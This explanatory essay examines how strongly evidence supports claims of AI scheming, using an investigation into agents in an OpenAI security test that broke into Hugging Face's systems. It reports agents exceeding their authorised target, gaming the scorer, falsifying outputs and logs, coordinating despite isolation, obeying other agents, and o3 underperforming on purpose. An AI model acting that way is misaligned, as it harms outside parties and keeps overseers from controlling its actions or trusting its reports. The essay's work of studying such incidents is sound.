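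Summerfield and colleagues also think that researchers too readily write that a model "pretends" or "understands". Defenders of such words reply that avoiding them would make papers much harder to follow, and that people mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant. If that character behaves as though it has goals, it seems reasonable to describe them, whatever is true of the underlying model. Either way, a researcher who uses a word like "goal" for a stable tendency is claiming a disposition and needs evidence for it.

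Perhaps the most important disagreement is over how much propensity matters. Summerfield and colleagues think a model that can scheme but always obeys is a much smaller risk, because people can tell it what to do. But that depends on who gives the orders, since in one run of the fraud scenario GPT-5.5 did harm by doing what the founder asked.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on a very large number of agents. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found in the records. They spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, took part under contract.

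This was a retrospective analysis of a closed set of records. The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI before they started, but they developed their categories and searches while working through the records.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents that used an unauthorised message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Messages and files on the board | Over 70,000 |
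| Agent transcripts reviewed | About 1,300 |
| Transcripts in which the agent had falsified some recorded output | At least 96 |

These counts are fairly reliable. To check for missing agents, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, though, and some agents had tampered with their own records. All the tampering they found was small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

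A single participation rate would be misleading because it depends on which agents are counted. About 700 of 1,200 agents took part in the attack, or 58%. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, only 3.5% took part. OpenAI also selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the message board, so they can't show what the other agents would have done if they had found it.

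The 700 agents' decisions were also not independent. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were reading each other's messages. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 700 as evidence of how often a large group of agents would do something like this. The conclusion should stay in the past tense: "About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board took part in the attack."

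### What the records suggest about motive

Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of roughly 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a solution obtained by cheating.

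The investigators studied motives by having AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave. A transcript could have several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Transcripts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
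| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the system that the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling agents labelled the scorer as the main motive in about 60 cases and solutions or records in about 30. Wijk and colleagues consider these two motives hard to tell apart, because an agent could also seek another agent's records to learn about the scorer. They didn't have time to check the labels closely.

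The 100 agents all joined within about an hour, so agents that joined after that may have had different reasons for joining. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. The labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol produced them and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

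The same weakness affects claims about what the agents didn't do. The searches found very little reasoning about hiding from people, and no agent that tried to alert a person to what was happening. Because the reader was unreliable, finding so little of this reasoning doesn't show that the agents had no intention of hiding.

The evidence that agents recognised they were exceeding their task is stronger because it comes partly from their own words. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. These quotations show that some agents produced such reasoning, but not how common it was among the 700.

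The tier 1 wording for motive would be: "In an AI-assisted reading of 100 transcripts, almost all the agents cited information about the scorer as a reason for joining. We think this was the main motive, but this needs testing."

### What would test the motive

To check the labels, two readers who don't know the AI's answers could first label a random sample from all 700 participants, using definitions written beforehand. This would show whether the table describes the transcripts correctly, but not whether the stated reasons caused the behaviour.

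That requires an experiment in a sealed simulation, with fake outside systems and the same kinds of tasks. The researchers would vary one possible cause at a time:

- **The scorer.** They tell some agents exactly how scoring works. If curiosity about the scorer was the main motive, far fewer of these agents should join an attack.
- **Impossible tasks.** They give some agents only tasks that can be solved. If frustration with broken tasks started the search for ways to cheat, it should mostly disappear.
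- **Other agents.** They remove requests and assignments from the board but leave the technical information. If agents joined because others asked them to, participation should fall.

The last of these matters because an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, which would be a different problem from a general willingness to attack outsiders.

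The researchers would also need many separate boards. If they explained the scoring to 1,000 agents on one board but not to 1,000 on another, they could not tell how much two such boards would differ by chance. Twenty boards of 100 agents would be much more informative.

OpenAI's o3 model seems to have underperformed on purpose in some evaluations. Researchers dispute whether innocent explanations are enough to account for this behaviour, and they are already using this kind of test to investigate. *Why did my model do that?* addresses the question with counterfactual tests, which change part of the situation to see whether the behaviour changes.

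An experiment on current behaviour still wouldn't explain how the agents came to behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

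The August investigation did not cover those questions or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. One reader on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident.

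### When weak evidence justifies precaution

Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should accept almost any sign of it as evidence. They are right that the stakes don't make a claim more likely to be true, but the stakes do affect how likely it needs to be before someone should act on it.

Suppose a company could require human approval whenever an agent tries to contact an outside system. The rule would cost $20,000 a month in lost time and would reliably prevent an incident costing $10 million. On these costs alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of such an incident is above 0.2% a month. Stopping all use of agents instead would cost $2 million a month, so it would be worth doing only if the chance were above 20% a month.

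An existence proof makes it hard for the company to defend a risk estimate of zero, which may be enough to justify a cheap precaution. It doesn't show whether the company's own risk is 0.1% or 1%, and a very expensive precaution needs better evidence, such as data on how often the behaviour occurs in similar settings or on whether the precaution would work.

Some decisions don't depend on a rate. OpenAI meant to keep the ExploitGym agents isolated, so a single message between two of them showed that the isolation had failed. The company had reason to repair it without knowing why the agents were talking. Their motive matters more for choosing a lasting fix. If the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, removing the impossible tasks and explaining the scoring might help a lot. If they were following other agents' requests, OpenAI would probably have to change how it trains agents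 to collaborate.

Precautions can also make an incident harder to investigate. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and closed it to researchers, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't test it. Taking the model out of ordinary use was sensible, even though its motive was unknown. But unless OpenAI lets a few investigators run it in a sealed system, researchers can test the explanations for its behaviour only on other models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have joined the attack for different reasons.
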